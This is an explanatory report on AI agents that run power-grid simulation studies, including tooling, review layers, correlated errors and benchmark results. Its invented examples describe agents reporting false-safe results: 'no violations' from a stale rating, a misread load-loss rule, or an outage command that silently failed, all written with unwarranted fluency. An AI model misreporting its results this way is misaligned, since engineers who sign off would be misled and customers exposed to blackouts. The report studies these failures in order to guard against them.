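# Safety and reliability of AI agents in power-grid engineering software

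## Grid studies, simulation software and the agents that run it

An electric utility that wants to connect a new power plant, or take a line out of service for repairs, first needs to know how the rest of the grid would respond. Engineers can't try the change on the live network, so they make it in a computer model of the grid and calculate whether any line, transformer or voltage would leave its permitted range. The calculation and the report on it make up a grid study. Since about 2025, research groups and a few utilities have begun to hand parts of this work to AI agents. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly chooses a software tool, reads the result and decides the next step.

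Utilities and grid operators use these studies to make expensive decisions. When a developer asks to connect a data centre, the utility uses a study to decide whether the existing grid can supply it or whether somebody must first pay for a new line. When a maintenance crew wants a line out of service tomorrow, the operator uses a study to check whether the remaining lines could survive one more failure. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) of RTE, the French transmission operator, write that the purpose is to test whether the network can withstand expected conditions, forecast changes, equipment failures and the operators' own corrective actions.

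Demand for studies has grown faster than the supply of engineers' time. Gao, Santos Xavier and Qiu (2026) reported in *Automate Grid Planning with Agentic AI*, a presentation to a conference of the US energy regulator, that over 2,060 gigawatts (GW) of generation and storage was waiting to connect at the end of 2025. A project takes about five years from request to operation, and roughly seven in ten drop out. Large consumers are queueing too. In *A Roadmap Towards Agentic Intelligence in Power Systems*, Xie (2025) told a committee of the Texas grid operator ERCOT that large-load requests had reached 189 GW, up from 56 GW in September 2024, with data centres making up 70% of the total. Software can speed up the studies, but that alone would not clear the queue, because projects also wait for permits, construction and equipment deliveries.

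### One study from request to approval

Gao and colleagues divide a conventional study into eight steps, from defining the scope to human review and approval. In an invented example of such a study, three identical lines supply a town that draws 450 megawatts (MW) on a hot afternoon, and a developer asks to connect a 60 MW data centre there.

The engineer first defines the question, the future years and weather to test, the failures to consider and the limits that apply. Much of this comes from reliability standards, which are binding rules on how companies plan and operate the grid. In North America, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and updates them. A planning standard for extreme heat and cold, TPL-008-1, took effect on 1 April 2026, according to the *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026), a notice from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional enforcement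 bodies, to the companies it oversees. Testing more assumptions about the future multiplies the work. Picault and Goubet report that RTE's ten-year development plan combines 18 sets of assumptions about production and consumption.

The engineer next prepares the study case, the data file that describes the grid's equipment, connections, ratings, demand and generation for a simulation. To study a data centre that will open in three years, the engineer assembles the file from forecasts and records that equipment owners supply. To study tomorrow's outage, the engineer can start from the output of the state estimator, control-room software that infers the grid's present condition from measurements and equipment status.

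The ratings in that file give the most power each piece of equipment may carry. The normal rating applies continuously. The emergency rating applies only for a limited time because the extra load wears the equipment, and the definition in OpenEI's *Emergency Rating* assumes an "acceptable loss of equipment life". A NERC (2015) white paper on operating limits explains that a line's most limiting component sets the rating of the whole line. Suppose each line into the town has a normal rating of 200 MW and a four-hour emergency rating of 240 MW.

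The engineer loads the case into a simulator, engineering software that computes how a modelled grid behaves. PSS/E and PowerFactory are two widely used examples. The basic calculation is the power flow, which gives the voltages and line loadings for a given network, generation and demand. Electricity does not follow an assigned route. It divides among all available paths according to their electrical properties, and at every junction (a "bus") the power must balance:

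$$P_i = V_i \sum_j V_j \left( G_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij} + B_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij} \right)$$

Here $P_i$ is the net power that enters the grid at bus $i$, $V_i$ and $V_j$ are voltage magnitudes, $\theta_{ij}$ is the difference between the voltage angles at the two buses, and $G_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ describe how the network connects them. A second equation of the same form covers reactive power, which supports voltage but delivers no net energy. These equations cannot be solved directly for a large grid, so the simulator guesses the voltages, calculates how far each bus is from balance, corrects the guess and repeats. The run has converged when the remaining mismatch is negligible. A run that does not converge gives no usable loadings, and the cause may be a typing error in the data or a real grid that could not hold its voltage.

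In the example, the three lines share the load equally (ignoring losses). Each carries 150 MW today and would carry 170 MW with the data centre, both well under 200 MW. A power flow with everything in service is the easy test, and the engineer then repeats it with equipment removed. A contingency is a loss tested in a study, such as the loss of a line, transformer or generator. Engineers write N-1 for one loss and N-2 for two. A grid with 10,000 pieces of equipment has 10,000 N-1 cases but almost 50 million N-2 pairs, so somebody has to choose which pairs to run.

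| Situation | Each line, all in service | Each remaining line, one lost | Against the 240 MW emergency rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, 450 MW | 150 MW | 225 MW | Within |
| With the data centre, 510 MW | 170 MW | 255 MW | 15 MW over |
| With the data centre and a fourth line | 127.5 MW | 170 MW | Within |

Today, if one line fails, each of the others carries 225 MW. That exceeds the normal rating but not the emergency rating, so operators would have four hours to reduce the flow. With the data centre connected, the same failure puts each remaining line above both ratings, and the study records a violation.

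The engineer now looks for remedies. A fourth line would solve the problem, but it would be cheaper to have the data centre agree to shed at least 30 MW the moment a line fails. Shedding 30 MW would bring the two remaining lines down to exactly 240 MW each, and operators would still have to find another 80 MW of relief within four hours to get back under the normal ratings. Each remedy changes the study case, so the engineer runs the contingencies again, and a real study repeats this process many times.

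A grid study ends with a report that contains tables, a conclusion and a recommendation. The next step is sign-off, the recorded approval of a study or action by a person who is accountable for it. That person typically reads the report but not the thousands of simulator runs behind it.

### What an agent adds

Engineers have long written scripts to repeat simulator runs, fixing the steps in advance. An agent instead works out the steps from a request in ordinary language. It makes tool calls, reads the output, decides what to run next and writes up the result.

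In *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies*, Etingov and Biswas (2026) describe an example from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. In a single request, they asked an agent to take a test model of the Texas grid, record voltage and frequency at ten generators, simulate ten seconds with a short circuit at one bus after five seconds, clear it 0.3 seconds later, and extract the results. This is a dynamic simulation, which follows the grid through the seconds after a disturbance, whereas a power flow gives only the settled state. The agent carried out the whole study in PSS/E using what the researchers call skills, which are written procedures that list the required inputs, the order of tool calls and the checks to make. The skills also require the agent to report missing or inconsistent data rather than improvise. The researchers present this as a proof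 of concept and did not systematically repeat the runs, so it shows that an agent can do such a study but not how often it would do it correctly.

The language model does none of the electrical calculations here. Gao and colleagues divide the work the same way, with existing tools doing the mathematics and the agent doing the routine work around them. This removes one large source of error, since language models are unreliable at computing power flows, but the agent still has plenty of influence over the answer. It may select the case, the contingencies and the settings, and the simulator will accurately solve whatever case it is given, even if it is the wrong one. The agent also writes the text that the engineer will read.

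The agent may also see only part of the output, because a contingency run on a large grid can produce more results than a language model can take in at once. Picault and Goubet's software therefore filters out non-binding limit violations or aggregates the results before the model reads them, and keeps the detail available on request. Any summary the agent writes then depends partly on what the filter let through.

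Many of these systems connect the agent to the simulator through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A small server program for the simulator publishes a list of functions with their inputs and outputs, and any agent that supports the protocol can find and call them. In *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Engineering*, Ghosh and Mittal (2025) consider portability the main benefit, because developers no longer need a separate connection for every pairing of model and software.

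That list of functions also limits what the agent can do. Etingov and Biswas's server offers 21 PSS/E functions and gives the agent no other way into the simulator. One of their two versions also let the agent run commands in a local shell to process results, so in that version the list limited its actions in PSS/E but not on the rest of the computer. RTE's server offers 34 tools, one of which exports a Python script so that an engineer can audit the work. Gao and colleagues' agent instead writes its own code against the simulation package's full programming interface, which lets it combine operations that nobody anticipated. They rely on code inspection, validation and a sandbox (an isolated environment for running the code) to contain mistakes. Neither approach is clearly safer in general. A fixed list rules out whole classes of action, but it does not protect against wrong inputs to permitted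 functions. Ghosh and Mittal found that no maker of power-system software yet offered an official MCP server when they wrote, which left users to build and test their own.

Qian Zhang and Le Xie of Harvard published an early statement of the whole idea, a road map called PowerAgent, in *IEEE Power and Energy Magazine* in autumn 2025. *Open-Source Agentic AI for the Power Grids*, PowerAgent's open-source project page, lists three components: language models and other large models adapted to power systems, MCP servers that give them access to simulators, and workflows that order the steps of a study. One demonstration checks a proposed data centre for overloaded lines, voltage violations and N-1 failures, much like the town example above. In *How AI can accelerate energy grid expansion and reduce your bill*, Xie and Zhang (2025) predicted that agents would cut the analysis of a connection request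 from months to weeks, with engineers still overseeing the results. But in his talk to the ERCOT committee, Xie listed agents' tendency to make mistakes on complex end-to-end tasks as one of the obstacles.

*GridMind* (2025) connected language models to power-flow and contingency solvers. Duke Energy worked with Amazon's cloud business to develop agents for grid-connection studies, according to Latitude Media.

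### Drafting, advising and acting

How much damage an agent's mistake can do depends largely on what the agent has authority to do. At the first level, the agent drafts a study, and an engineer reviews the draft before anyone acts on it. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that works with utilities, has built an assistant of this type. *Building a Prototype Agentic Artificial Intelligence Platform for Transmission Planning* (McGuinness, 2025) describes a version in which the engineer and the AI define the study together, and the AI then configures the simulations, runs them and drafts the report. By March 2026 EPRI was showing an assistant called Raphson. According to EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), Raphson writes a scope of work for the engineer to approve, sets up batches of simulations and produces charts and reports. It also solves basic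 problems with models and simulations, which can mean altering the study case.

At the second level, the agent advises a control-room operator. EPRI's aLLarMa application answers plain-language questions about grid alarms, explains the results and, since its latest update, suggests basic actions. An operator may have minutes to decide whether to act on a suggestion, while a planning engineer has days or weeks, so the operator has much less chance to check it against an independent calculation. EPRI claims that aLLarMa's design eliminates invented answers, but this is a developer's claim about its own product.

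At the third level, the agent changes equipment settings itself, for example by opening a switch, setting a battery's output or disconnecting some demand. *Grid-Agent* (2025) chooses these kinds of actions to clear overloads and voltage problems, but it does so in simulations of standard test networks, where a bad choice does no damage.

The same language model could serve at any of the three levels, since the level depends on the model's tools and permissions. Picault and Goubet therefore want access to depend on the user's role, so that someone in grid operations cannot reach the tools planners use to change the structure of the network. Most of the available evidence concerns drafting, some concerns advice to operators, and very little concerns agents that act on real equipment.

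An error in a grid study can eventually cause a blackout. Suppose the study for the town had left out the loss of a line, and an engineer had signed it. The utility connects the data centre, and for two years nothing goes wrong because each of the three lines can safely carry 170 MW. Then one line fails on a hot afternoon, and the other two carry 255 MW each, above their emergency rating of 240 MW. Overloaded conductors heat up and sag. If one of them touches a tree, or a protective relay disconnects it, the last line has to carry all 510 MW, and the town probably loses power.

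Operators have a fair chance of spotting this in advance, since control rooms run their own contingency checks on the state estimator's model of the grid. But by then the data centre is already drawing power, and the remaining options, such as cutting off somebody's supply, are worse than the ones the planner had. The control room may also be using the same wrong number. According to NERC's white paper, equipment ratings are used in both planning and operating the grid, and operators need them to set operating limits. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) describes how a misreported voltage limit can carry over into a decision about which plants should run, and how a missed contingency violation can damage equipment or cause a blackout.

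An agent can introduce such an error by misreading a reliability standard, by using stale data that no longer describe the grid or the rule in force, or by passing on a result that no person or program has checked.

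## How a wrong study result arises and reaches a decision

One small, invented example can produce all three errors. Two identical 138 kV lines run side by side to an area that draws 160 MW. A new customer there asks for 20 MW of firm supply, which means that the utility has no right to interrupt it to relieve the grid. Until last year each line had an emergency rating of 190 MVA. Then a survey found that the conductors hung too close to the ground, and the owner cut the rating to 170 MVA. (Engineers rate lines in megavolt-amperes, which count reactive power as well. If losses and reactive power are ignored, 1 MVA equals 1 MW.)

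With the customer connected and both lines in service, each line carries 90 MW. If one fails, the other carries all 180 MW, or 106% of its emergency rating. The correct conclusion is that the utility must strengthen the supply before it offers firm service. An agent can reach the opposite conclusion in at least three ways:

| What goes wrong | Calculation | Agent reports | Check that would expose it |
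|---|---|---|---|
| The study case has the old rating | 180 / 190 | 95% | Compare ratings with the owner's current records |
| The agent counts cutting off the customer as a remedy | 160 / 170 | 94% | Compare the demand served before and after the outage |
| The outage command removes no line | 90 / 170 | 53% | Confirm that the failed line carries nothing |

All three are false-safe conclusions, meaning they claim without valid support that a grid condition is secure when it is unsafe. Errors can also go the other way. If the owner had raised the rating, the old figure might have led the utility to demand an unnecessary line. Whoever had to pay for that line would probably question it, but a report that finds no problem gives nobody a reason to look again.

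### A rating that is out of date

In the first case, the simulator correctly calculates a flow of 180 MW on the remaining line. It divides this by the 190 MVA rating in the study case and returns a loading of 95%. Rerunning the study case gives the same result, even in a different simulator.

Several sensible safeguards would miss this error. Rojas and colleagues propose that agents report only "solver-grounded" numbers, which come from a trusted calculation tool and have passed a check. The 95% comes from a trusted tool, but a test for convergence or power balance does not check the age of a rating. *PFAgent* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a power-flow agent with a separate program that loaded the same case, applied the same changes and compared the answers to within 0.0001. This is a good way to find coding mistakes, but here both calculations would take the 190 from the same file.

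Recording a hash of each data file does not catch a stale rating either. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour (2026), in *AI Agents Executing an RMS and EMT Ride-Through Workflow*, had two agents study how a battery and a data centre would ride through faults on a synthetic Texas grid, and told them to record a hash of each public data file. A matching hash proves that the file has not changed, so a file with an outdated rating still passes the check.

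To expose the error, a program has to compare the study case with the owner's current equipment records before the run. It should also print each rating's source and date next to the loading, so that a reviewer can see how old the 190 figure is. The version of NERC's planning standard TPL-001 attached to *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval of Erratum* (2020) already requires planners' models to represent existing facilities and to use data consistent with MOD-032, the standard under which owners supply modelling data. But the comparison will also miss the error if nobody has updated the equipment records.

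### A misread rule

In the second case, the agent has the right rating and finds the 106% loading. It then looks for a remedy and decides that the utility can disconnect the new customer whenever a line fails. That would leave 160 MW on the remaining line, or 94% of its rating.

Whether the utility may plan on cutting off the new customer depends on a table in NERC's *TPL-001-5.1*, which took effect on 1 July 2023. For each kind of failure, the table specifies whether the planned response may include "non-consequential load loss". If customers lose supply because the failed equipment was their only connection, the loss is consequential, and the standard accepts it after any failure. Under the US energy regulator's definition, published on govinfo, removing any planned firm load that the failed equipment did not directly serve is non-consequential. The new customer still has a working line,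 so cutting off its supply would be non-consequential.

The firm contract also matters, because the definition in NERC's *Standard TPL-001-1* (2010), an early draft, covers only non-interruptible load. If the data centre in the town example agreed in advance to shed 30 MW, that part of its demand would probably fall outside the restriction, but the customer here has made no such agreement.

For the loss of a single circuit, the table's entry is "No" at every voltage, with a footnote. At 300 kV and below, which includes these lines, the entry is "Yes" for a fault on a section of a substation's busbar, for a fault combined with a stuck breaker, and for the loss of two adjacent circuits on the same towers. The two lines may well share towers, so an agent could easily choose that last row by mistake and conclude that the table gives permission. On a 345 kV line, two of those three entries would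 be "No". The table is also easier to misread in text copied from the PDF, where the footnote number runs into the word and the single-circuit entry becomes "No12".

Footnote 12 makes the "No" conditional. It lets planners rely on cutting load in limited circumstances, and US companies may never plan to cut more than 75 MW this way. To rely on a cut in the first five years of a plan, they must take the proposal through an open process with advance notice, meetings and written answers to objections. For a cut in the first year, regulators must also raise no objection if the failure is above 300 kV or the cut is 25 MW or more. A 20 MW cut at 138 kV is below both thresholds, so the utility would need the open process but not that regulatory review. An agent might check only that 20 MW is below the 25 MW and 75 MW limits and miss the open process. Nobody has held that process in the example,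 so the 94% figure has no support.

Planners seem to use the exception rarely. In a report on the previous version of the standard, NERC wrote that it had received no requests under the footnote, although small load cuts may never need to go to NERC. A separate clause lets planners cut load when events beyond their control delay a permanent fix, as long as they document the situation and are working to resolve it.

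Sometimes the text of the standard is wrong. In its 2020 petition, NERC asked to correct a cross-reference in TPL-001-5. One clause was meant to excuse planners from fixing a problem that appeared in only one sensitivity case, a run with deliberately changed assumptions. After a renumbering, the clause referred to the part about planned outages instead. An agent that followed the uncorrected text literally could conclude that an overload found in a planned-outage study needed no remedy.

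Recalculating the 94% would not expose the misreading if the second run made the same cut in demand. A program can detect the cut by comparing the demand served before and after each outage. It would find that the study supplied 160 MW instead of the required 180 MW, and could hold the result until the agent cites a permission for the cut that an engineer accepts. Engineers can also decide in advance how to interpret the standard, so that the agent looks up permitted remedies instead of reinterpreting the standard for every study.

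Similarly, Kemabonta and colleagues fixed their pass and fail criteria in a file before simulating the first fault and forbade the agents to loosen them. They still had to replace a stopping rule that ended some runs wrongly, and the test they finally applied for generators losing synchronism differed from the one in the file. Locking a rule also preserves any mistake in it, so someone has to get the interpretation right the first time.

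### An outage that never took place

Parallel lines connect the same two places, so a simulator needs a further identifier, such as 1 or 2, to tell them apart. In the third case, the agent tries to remove line 3, which does not exist. Some software would stop with an error, but the agent's script skips the command and runs the power flow on the intact grid. The agent then presents 53% as the loading with one line out.

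Language models do guess identifiers. To deal with this, She et al. load the case first and give the model a list of the real identifiers and the buses they connect. The list would catch line 3, but not a request for a real line in another part of the grid, because that identifier is valid. Checking the result would catch both mistakes, because after the outage the failed line must carry nothing and the other must carry about twice as much as before. A reviewer could also work out by hand that 180 MW on a single 170 MVA line is a loading above 100%, not 53%.

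Researchers who use agents for other kinds of simulation have run into the same problem. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), on software that models the motion of atoms, distinguishes loud errors from silent ones. If a user asks for a time step of 2 femtoseconds and the agent sets 10, the simulation crashes. If the agent sets 3, the simulation finishes with plausible-looking results, but the physics is wrong, and only someone who inspects the script can find the error.

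*Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026) gives a clearer example from electronic circuits, with no language model involved. Two equal resistors should divide 5 volts in half. When the researchers left the far end of the second resistor unconnected, the simulator returned 5.00 volts instead of 2.50 and gave no warning. A separate program that checked the connections flagged the fault.

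Identical output from different simulations is another clue that a command failed. Kemabonta and colleagues found that the saved result files for two of their simulated disturbances were the same, and counted them as one result. In the two-line example, the outage results would exactly match those for the intact grid. A program can easily search for such matches, but a match doesn't prove that a command failed, since different disturbances can have the same effect.

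### Failed runs and empty tables

An agent may not notice that a power flow failed to converge. In *blown up power flow code* (Ali, 2017), a PSS/E forum user reported that the solve command returned 0 whether the case had converged or blown up. Another user replied that a separate function, `solved()`, gives the outcome. This is a single exchange, and the software may have changed since 2017. An agent that took the 0 to mean success would continue the study with meaningless voltages.

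An agent that notices a run has failed to converge still has to interpret the failure. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) cautions that non-convergence does not by itself prove that a condition is physically impossible. But if the run failed because the grid could not hold its voltage, it is the most important run in the study.

Kemabonta and colleagues had to correct two opposite errors. A shortcut to speed up the solver produced a false voltage collapse in one case, and elsewhere the agent treated a genuine runaway in the simulated grid as a numerical problem. In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026), one of four agents identified none of the outages that left the grid with no feasible solution. It is safer for the agent to mark a failed run as unresolved, keep the solver's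 log and leave the judgement to an engineer.

Empty tables cause a related error. A limit report often lists only violations, so a secure grid produces an empty table. The table can also be empty because the run never converged, the contingency list was empty, a filter omitted the relevant line, or a line had no rating on file. An agent may report "no violations" in any of these cases. To help distinguish them, the program should count the outages it applied and solved. If the agent had to test two outages, "2 applied, 2 solved, 0 violations" supports the conclusion, but "2 applied, 0 solved, 0 violations" does not. The program should also count the lines it compared with a rating.

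### From a number to a connection

A wrong number in a results file becomes harmful when the agent reports 95% as "no violations", the engineer signs the report, and the utility offers the customer a connection without a new line. Each document tends to omit something a sceptical reader would need. The results file has the 190 next to the 95%, the summary may have only the 95%, and the connection agreement probably has neither. Rojas and colleagues point out that language models present correct and incorrect numbers with the same confidence and in the same format, so an operator cannot judge them without rerunning the trusted tool. Rerunning it would not help if the error comes from a stale rating.

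Later studies may then rely on the signed one. The planning standard lets planners reuse a study for up to five years, or longer with a technical justification, if the system it represents has not materially changed. A lower rating could well be a material change, but a planner who has only the old case won't know about it. The next applicant's study will also start from a grid that already includes the 20 MW customer.

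An evidence log records an agent's tool calls, inputs, results and submitted claims. An engineer can use it to trace a conclusion such as "no violations" back to the run that produced it and the rating used in that run. She et al. built their agent to save its code, its output and any repairs for this reason. But the log does not detect errors by itself, so someone has to open it and know that the 190 rating is out of date.

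### Why layers of checking may not multiply

One response to these problems is to add checks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of studies contain an error, software catches 80% of the errors, and a reviewer catches 70% of the rest. Out of 1,000 studies, 50 are wrong. Ten of those get past the software, and three of the ten also get past the reviewer, so 0.3% of all studies contain an undetected error.

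Now suppose that 10 of the 50 errors lie in data that the agent, the software and the reviewer all share, such as equipment records that still contain the old rating. None of them catches those. The other 40 go through the same checks as before: 8 get past the software, and on average 2.4 get past the reviewer. In total, 12.4 studies in 1,000 are wrong when the engineer signs them. That is about 1.2%, four times the first estimate. In general the share that gets through is

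$$e\,\left[\,s + (1-s)(1-a)(1-b)\,\right]$$

where $e$ is the share of studies with an error, $s$ is the fraction of errors that no layer can see, and $a$ and $b$ are the catch rates of the software and the reviewer for the other errors. However good the checks become, the result cannot fall below $es$, which is 1% here. Raising the software's catch rate from 80% to 95% reduces the 12.4 wrong studies only to 10.6. Halving the shared errors reduces them to 7.7. A utility might therefore gain more from an independent source of ratings, such as a field survey, than from a stricter checking program.

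The one-fifth figure is a guess, but experiments outside the power industry have found that errors coincide far more often than they would by chance. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write the same missile-interception program using various models, tools and programming languages. They then ran a million inputs through each of the 48 versions that passed an entry test. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. The difference arose largely because many versions contained the same geometrical mistake.

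Redundancy still helped. When three versions voted, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. But in the worst groups of three, a majority was wrong on 419 inputs, so voting could not correct those errors.

A second language model may therefore be a weaker reviewer than it appears. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters on a set of 50 questions. Using a different model only partly solves this, because different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one dataset, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, and a model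 that graded others tended to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself.

The 60% figure should not be applied to grid studies, because Kim and colleagues used quiz questions, which are very different, and tested models that are now old. The general pattern probably applies to misread rules, since both models would read the same awkward table. Changing the reviewer does not help with a stale rating, because any model or person working from the old file will get 95%.

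### The comparison with human engineers

These failures can also happen without an agent. Engineers use old ratings, misread tables and mistype circuit numbers, and wrong models have contributed to real disturbances. Different people also make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, which Ron and colleagues used as the model for theirs, 27 programmers at two universities worked separately, yet their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. The checks described above would catch an engineer's error as well as an agent's. Agents have an advantage because software can record every step they take, while much of an engineer's reasoning is never written down.

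The objection is right about how errors arise, but agents change how many studies there are and how people review them. The agents run by Kemabonta and colleagues took 3.8 days to go from the first message to an integrated report, including 44 simulations of the full grid. The researchers sent at least 63 messages during that time. Of the ten errors they list, which can't include any that went unnoticed, their own oversight caught six and the agents' built-in checks caught two.

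Suppose a utility uses this speed to produce ten times as many studies with the same reviewers, and their catch rate falls from 70% to 30% because they have less time for each study. In the shared-error example, the number of wrong studies that get past review rises from about 12 in 1,000 to 156 in 10,000. Most of the increase comes from the higher volume, which is useful because ten times as many applicants get an answer. The risk per study rises by only about a quarter, but the grid is exposed to all 156 wrong studies.

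Fluent writing also removes a clue that helps reviewers find errors. A hurried engineer may leave out a unit or an explanation, which shows the reviewer where to check more closely. The reviewer can also ask how sure the engineer was of the rating. An agent can write an equally polished report whether the loading is a correct 106% or a meaningless 53%, and if asked how confident it is, its answer may be no more reliable than the report.

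An agent can also repeat the same error in every study it does. Suppose that 20 engineers each do 50 studies, and that each engineer has a 5% chance of misreading the load-loss table. On average, one engineer misreads it, and 50 of the 1,000 studies rest on the misreading. If a single agent does all 1,000 studies, with the same 5% chance that its instructions contain the misreading, the average is also 50, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000.

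The same mistake repeated across a whole region could be worse than twenty separate cases of 50, because the utility might find several lines short of capacity at once. It may also be easier to discover, since engineers who found one wrong study would then find all the others. They could then correct the agent's instructions in an afternoon, but the utility would still have to deal with every connection it had already approved.

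## Tests of reading and calculation without a simulator

The simplest way to measure how often a language model makes such errors is to test it on engineering problems with known answers. Several groups have done this without connecting the model to a power-system simulator. These tests are less like real work, in which a simulator does the calculations, but an agent with a simulator still has to read the rule, notice when data are missing and decide what a result means.

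### Answers from the model alone

In *PS-HalluBench*, Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026) asked ten language models the same 200 questions, with no access to a solver, code or document search. The researchers wrote the questions by hand and made them deliberately hard. Two of them marked all 2,000 answers separately, without knowing which model had produced which. They agreed on 97.85% of the answers and settled the other 43 by discussion.

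| Type of question (40 of each) | Correct, all ten models | Correct, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate a quantity or find the best option | 31% | 60% |
| Work out which parts of a network connect | 30% | 70% |
| Find violations of operating limits | 21.75% | 62.5% |
| Judge whether a premise is true | 55.25% | 87.5% |
| Judge whether there is enough information to answer | 58.75% | 87.5% |
| All 200 questions | 39.35% | 73.5% |

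The 39% average is a poor guide to how well the model a utility would choose would score. Six of the ten models are small, with about 12 billion parameters or fewer, and overall scores ranged from 18.5% to 73.5%. GPT-5.4 scored highest in every category. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may well score higher.

Finding limit violations is the category closest to a grid study. The model has to work out the voltages and flows, sometimes after an outage, and compare them with their limits. It fails the question if it misses any violation, reports one that doesn't exist or names the wrong component. Chowdhury and colleagues accepted numerical answers within 2% of the true value, but an error of that size can hide a violation by turning a loading of 101% into 99%.

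GPT-5.4 got 25 of these 40 questions right, but with so few questions, its true rate could easily be 15 points higher or lower. The published results also don't show how many of the 15 wrong answers were missed violations rather than false alarms, which would matter much more to a utility than the total.

Of the 40 questions about missing information, 21 were unanswerable, and the correct response was to say so. In one of them, a lossless AC line joins two buses with voltage magnitudes of 1.00 and 1.01 per unit (multiples of the nominal voltage), and the model must say which way active power flows. The direction depends on the difference between the voltage angles, which the question leaves out, and not on which voltage is higher, as it would in a battery circuit. The ten models together handled 41% of the unanswerable questions correctly, compared with 78% of the answerable ones. In a grid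 study, the missing information might be a line's rating.

GPT-5.4 got only five of the 40 questions wrong, so it must have handled at least 16 of the 21 unanswerable ones correctly, or 76%, which is much better than 41%. The researchers did not encourage the models to decline a question or challenge its premise. A developer could easily add such an instruction to an agent, and it would probably help, though the study did not measure by how much.

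### What network data and a solver add

Most engineers would object to using a language model this way and would give it the network data and a solver instead. Chowdhury and colleagues tried both with GPT-5.4.

Supplying verified network data raised GPT-5.4's score on the questions about connections from 70% to 97.5%, correcting 11 answers and introducing no new mistakes. Most of the original errors were failures of memory. In 30 of the 40 questions, the model had to recall the layout of a standard test network that researchers use to compare methods. The other ten questions included the layout, and the model got nine of them right without the added data. An agent studying a real grid would read the connections from the study case file, so the 70% score understates what it could do. The 97.5% score applies only if that file is correct.

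For the solver, the researchers wrote 40 new problems. In each, the model had to choose where to put one to three small generators on a local distribution network of 10 to 69 buses. The best placement was the one with the lowest value of

$$J = P_{\text{loss}} + 3\sum_i \left(|V_i| - 1\right)^2$$

where $P_{\text{loss}}$ is the power lost in the lines and the sum penalises voltages that stray from nominal. Some problems also had strict voltage and line limits. GPT-5.4 proposed placements, and the solver returned the value of $J$ for each one and any limits it broke. In the five-round version, the model tried two placements at a time and used the results to choose the next two. Every method with a solver could test at most ten placements.

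| Method | Best placement found | Average excess over the best $J$ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 20% | 9.4% | 147 s |
| GPT-5.4 and solver, one round | 42.5% | 11.0% | 79 s |
| GPT-5.4 and solver, five rounds | 70% | 2.9% | 445 s |
| Random choice and solver | 23% | 8.9% | 0.025 s |
| Simple heuristic and solver | 55% | 21.8% | 0.024 s |

The heuristic ranked locations by how much demand lay beyond them and how far along the feeder they were. It found the best placement 55% of the time, so the language model contributed much less than the rise from 20% to 70% suggests. But when the model missed the best placement, it fell short of the best result by much less, on average, than the heuristic did when it missed.

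For these problems, an agent would have done better than either method by writing a loop that tested every placement. The largest problem had 2,278 possible placements, and the researchers found the correct answers by trying them all. If ten solver calls take 0.024 seconds, 2,278 calls should take roughly six seconds, or somewhat longer on the bigger networks. GPT-5.4 typically took more than seven minutes and was still wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Testing every combination isn't feasible when there are billions of them, so a method that guesses well is more valuable on problems of that size.

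The researchers did not repeat the limit-checking questions with a solver, although those had the lowest scores. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for agents that have power-flow tools.

### Agents that write their own calculations

In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026), agents that could write and run their own code did far better. The benchmark has 41 types of task, including fault currents, relay settings, generator schedules and contingency screening. The agent reads the data, constraints and required format from one file and writes its answer to another. A program then recomputes the relevant quantities and gives a score between 0 and 1. An answer that breaks a hard constraint, such as a generator's maximum output, scores zero. The agent's written explanation does not affect the score.

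In June 2026 Trashchenkov ran three agents once on each published task. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Cursor's agent with Composer 2.5 both averaged 0.973, and the open-source agent OpenCode with a free DeepSeek model averaged 0.951. He then generated a new case of each type from a private random seed, so that no model could have seen it in training. On these cases the agents scored 0.995, 1.000 and 0.973 respectively, so they probably had not just memorised the published answers. All three failed one published task, on scheduling electric-vehicle batteries for an outage. Codex and Cursor also lost marks on the published contingency-screening task, scoring 0.9 each.

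Cheaper and more widely available models did worse, and their scores depended heavily on the harness, the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and working loop. Trashchenkov ran four such models in both OpenCode and Aider, a harness built for editing code. Kimi K2.5 scored highest, with 0.93 in OpenCode and 0.85 in Aider. GLM-4.6 scored 0.78 in OpenCode but only 0.44 in Aider. These scores come from single runs and would vary if he repeated them, but a gap of 0.34 for the same model is large enough to take seriously. If a utility tests a model in one harness and deploys it in another, the test doesn't reliably measure how the deployed agent will perform.

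The errors included a fault current a thousand times too small, battery schedules that went outside the permitted range of charge, and a failure to flag that part of a grid had become an island. One agent reversed a ride-through verdict, which states whether a generator meets the requirement to stay connected during a voltage dip. An engineer who expected 10,000 amperes would notice an answer of 10, but could miss a reversed verdict because nothing about it looks wrong.

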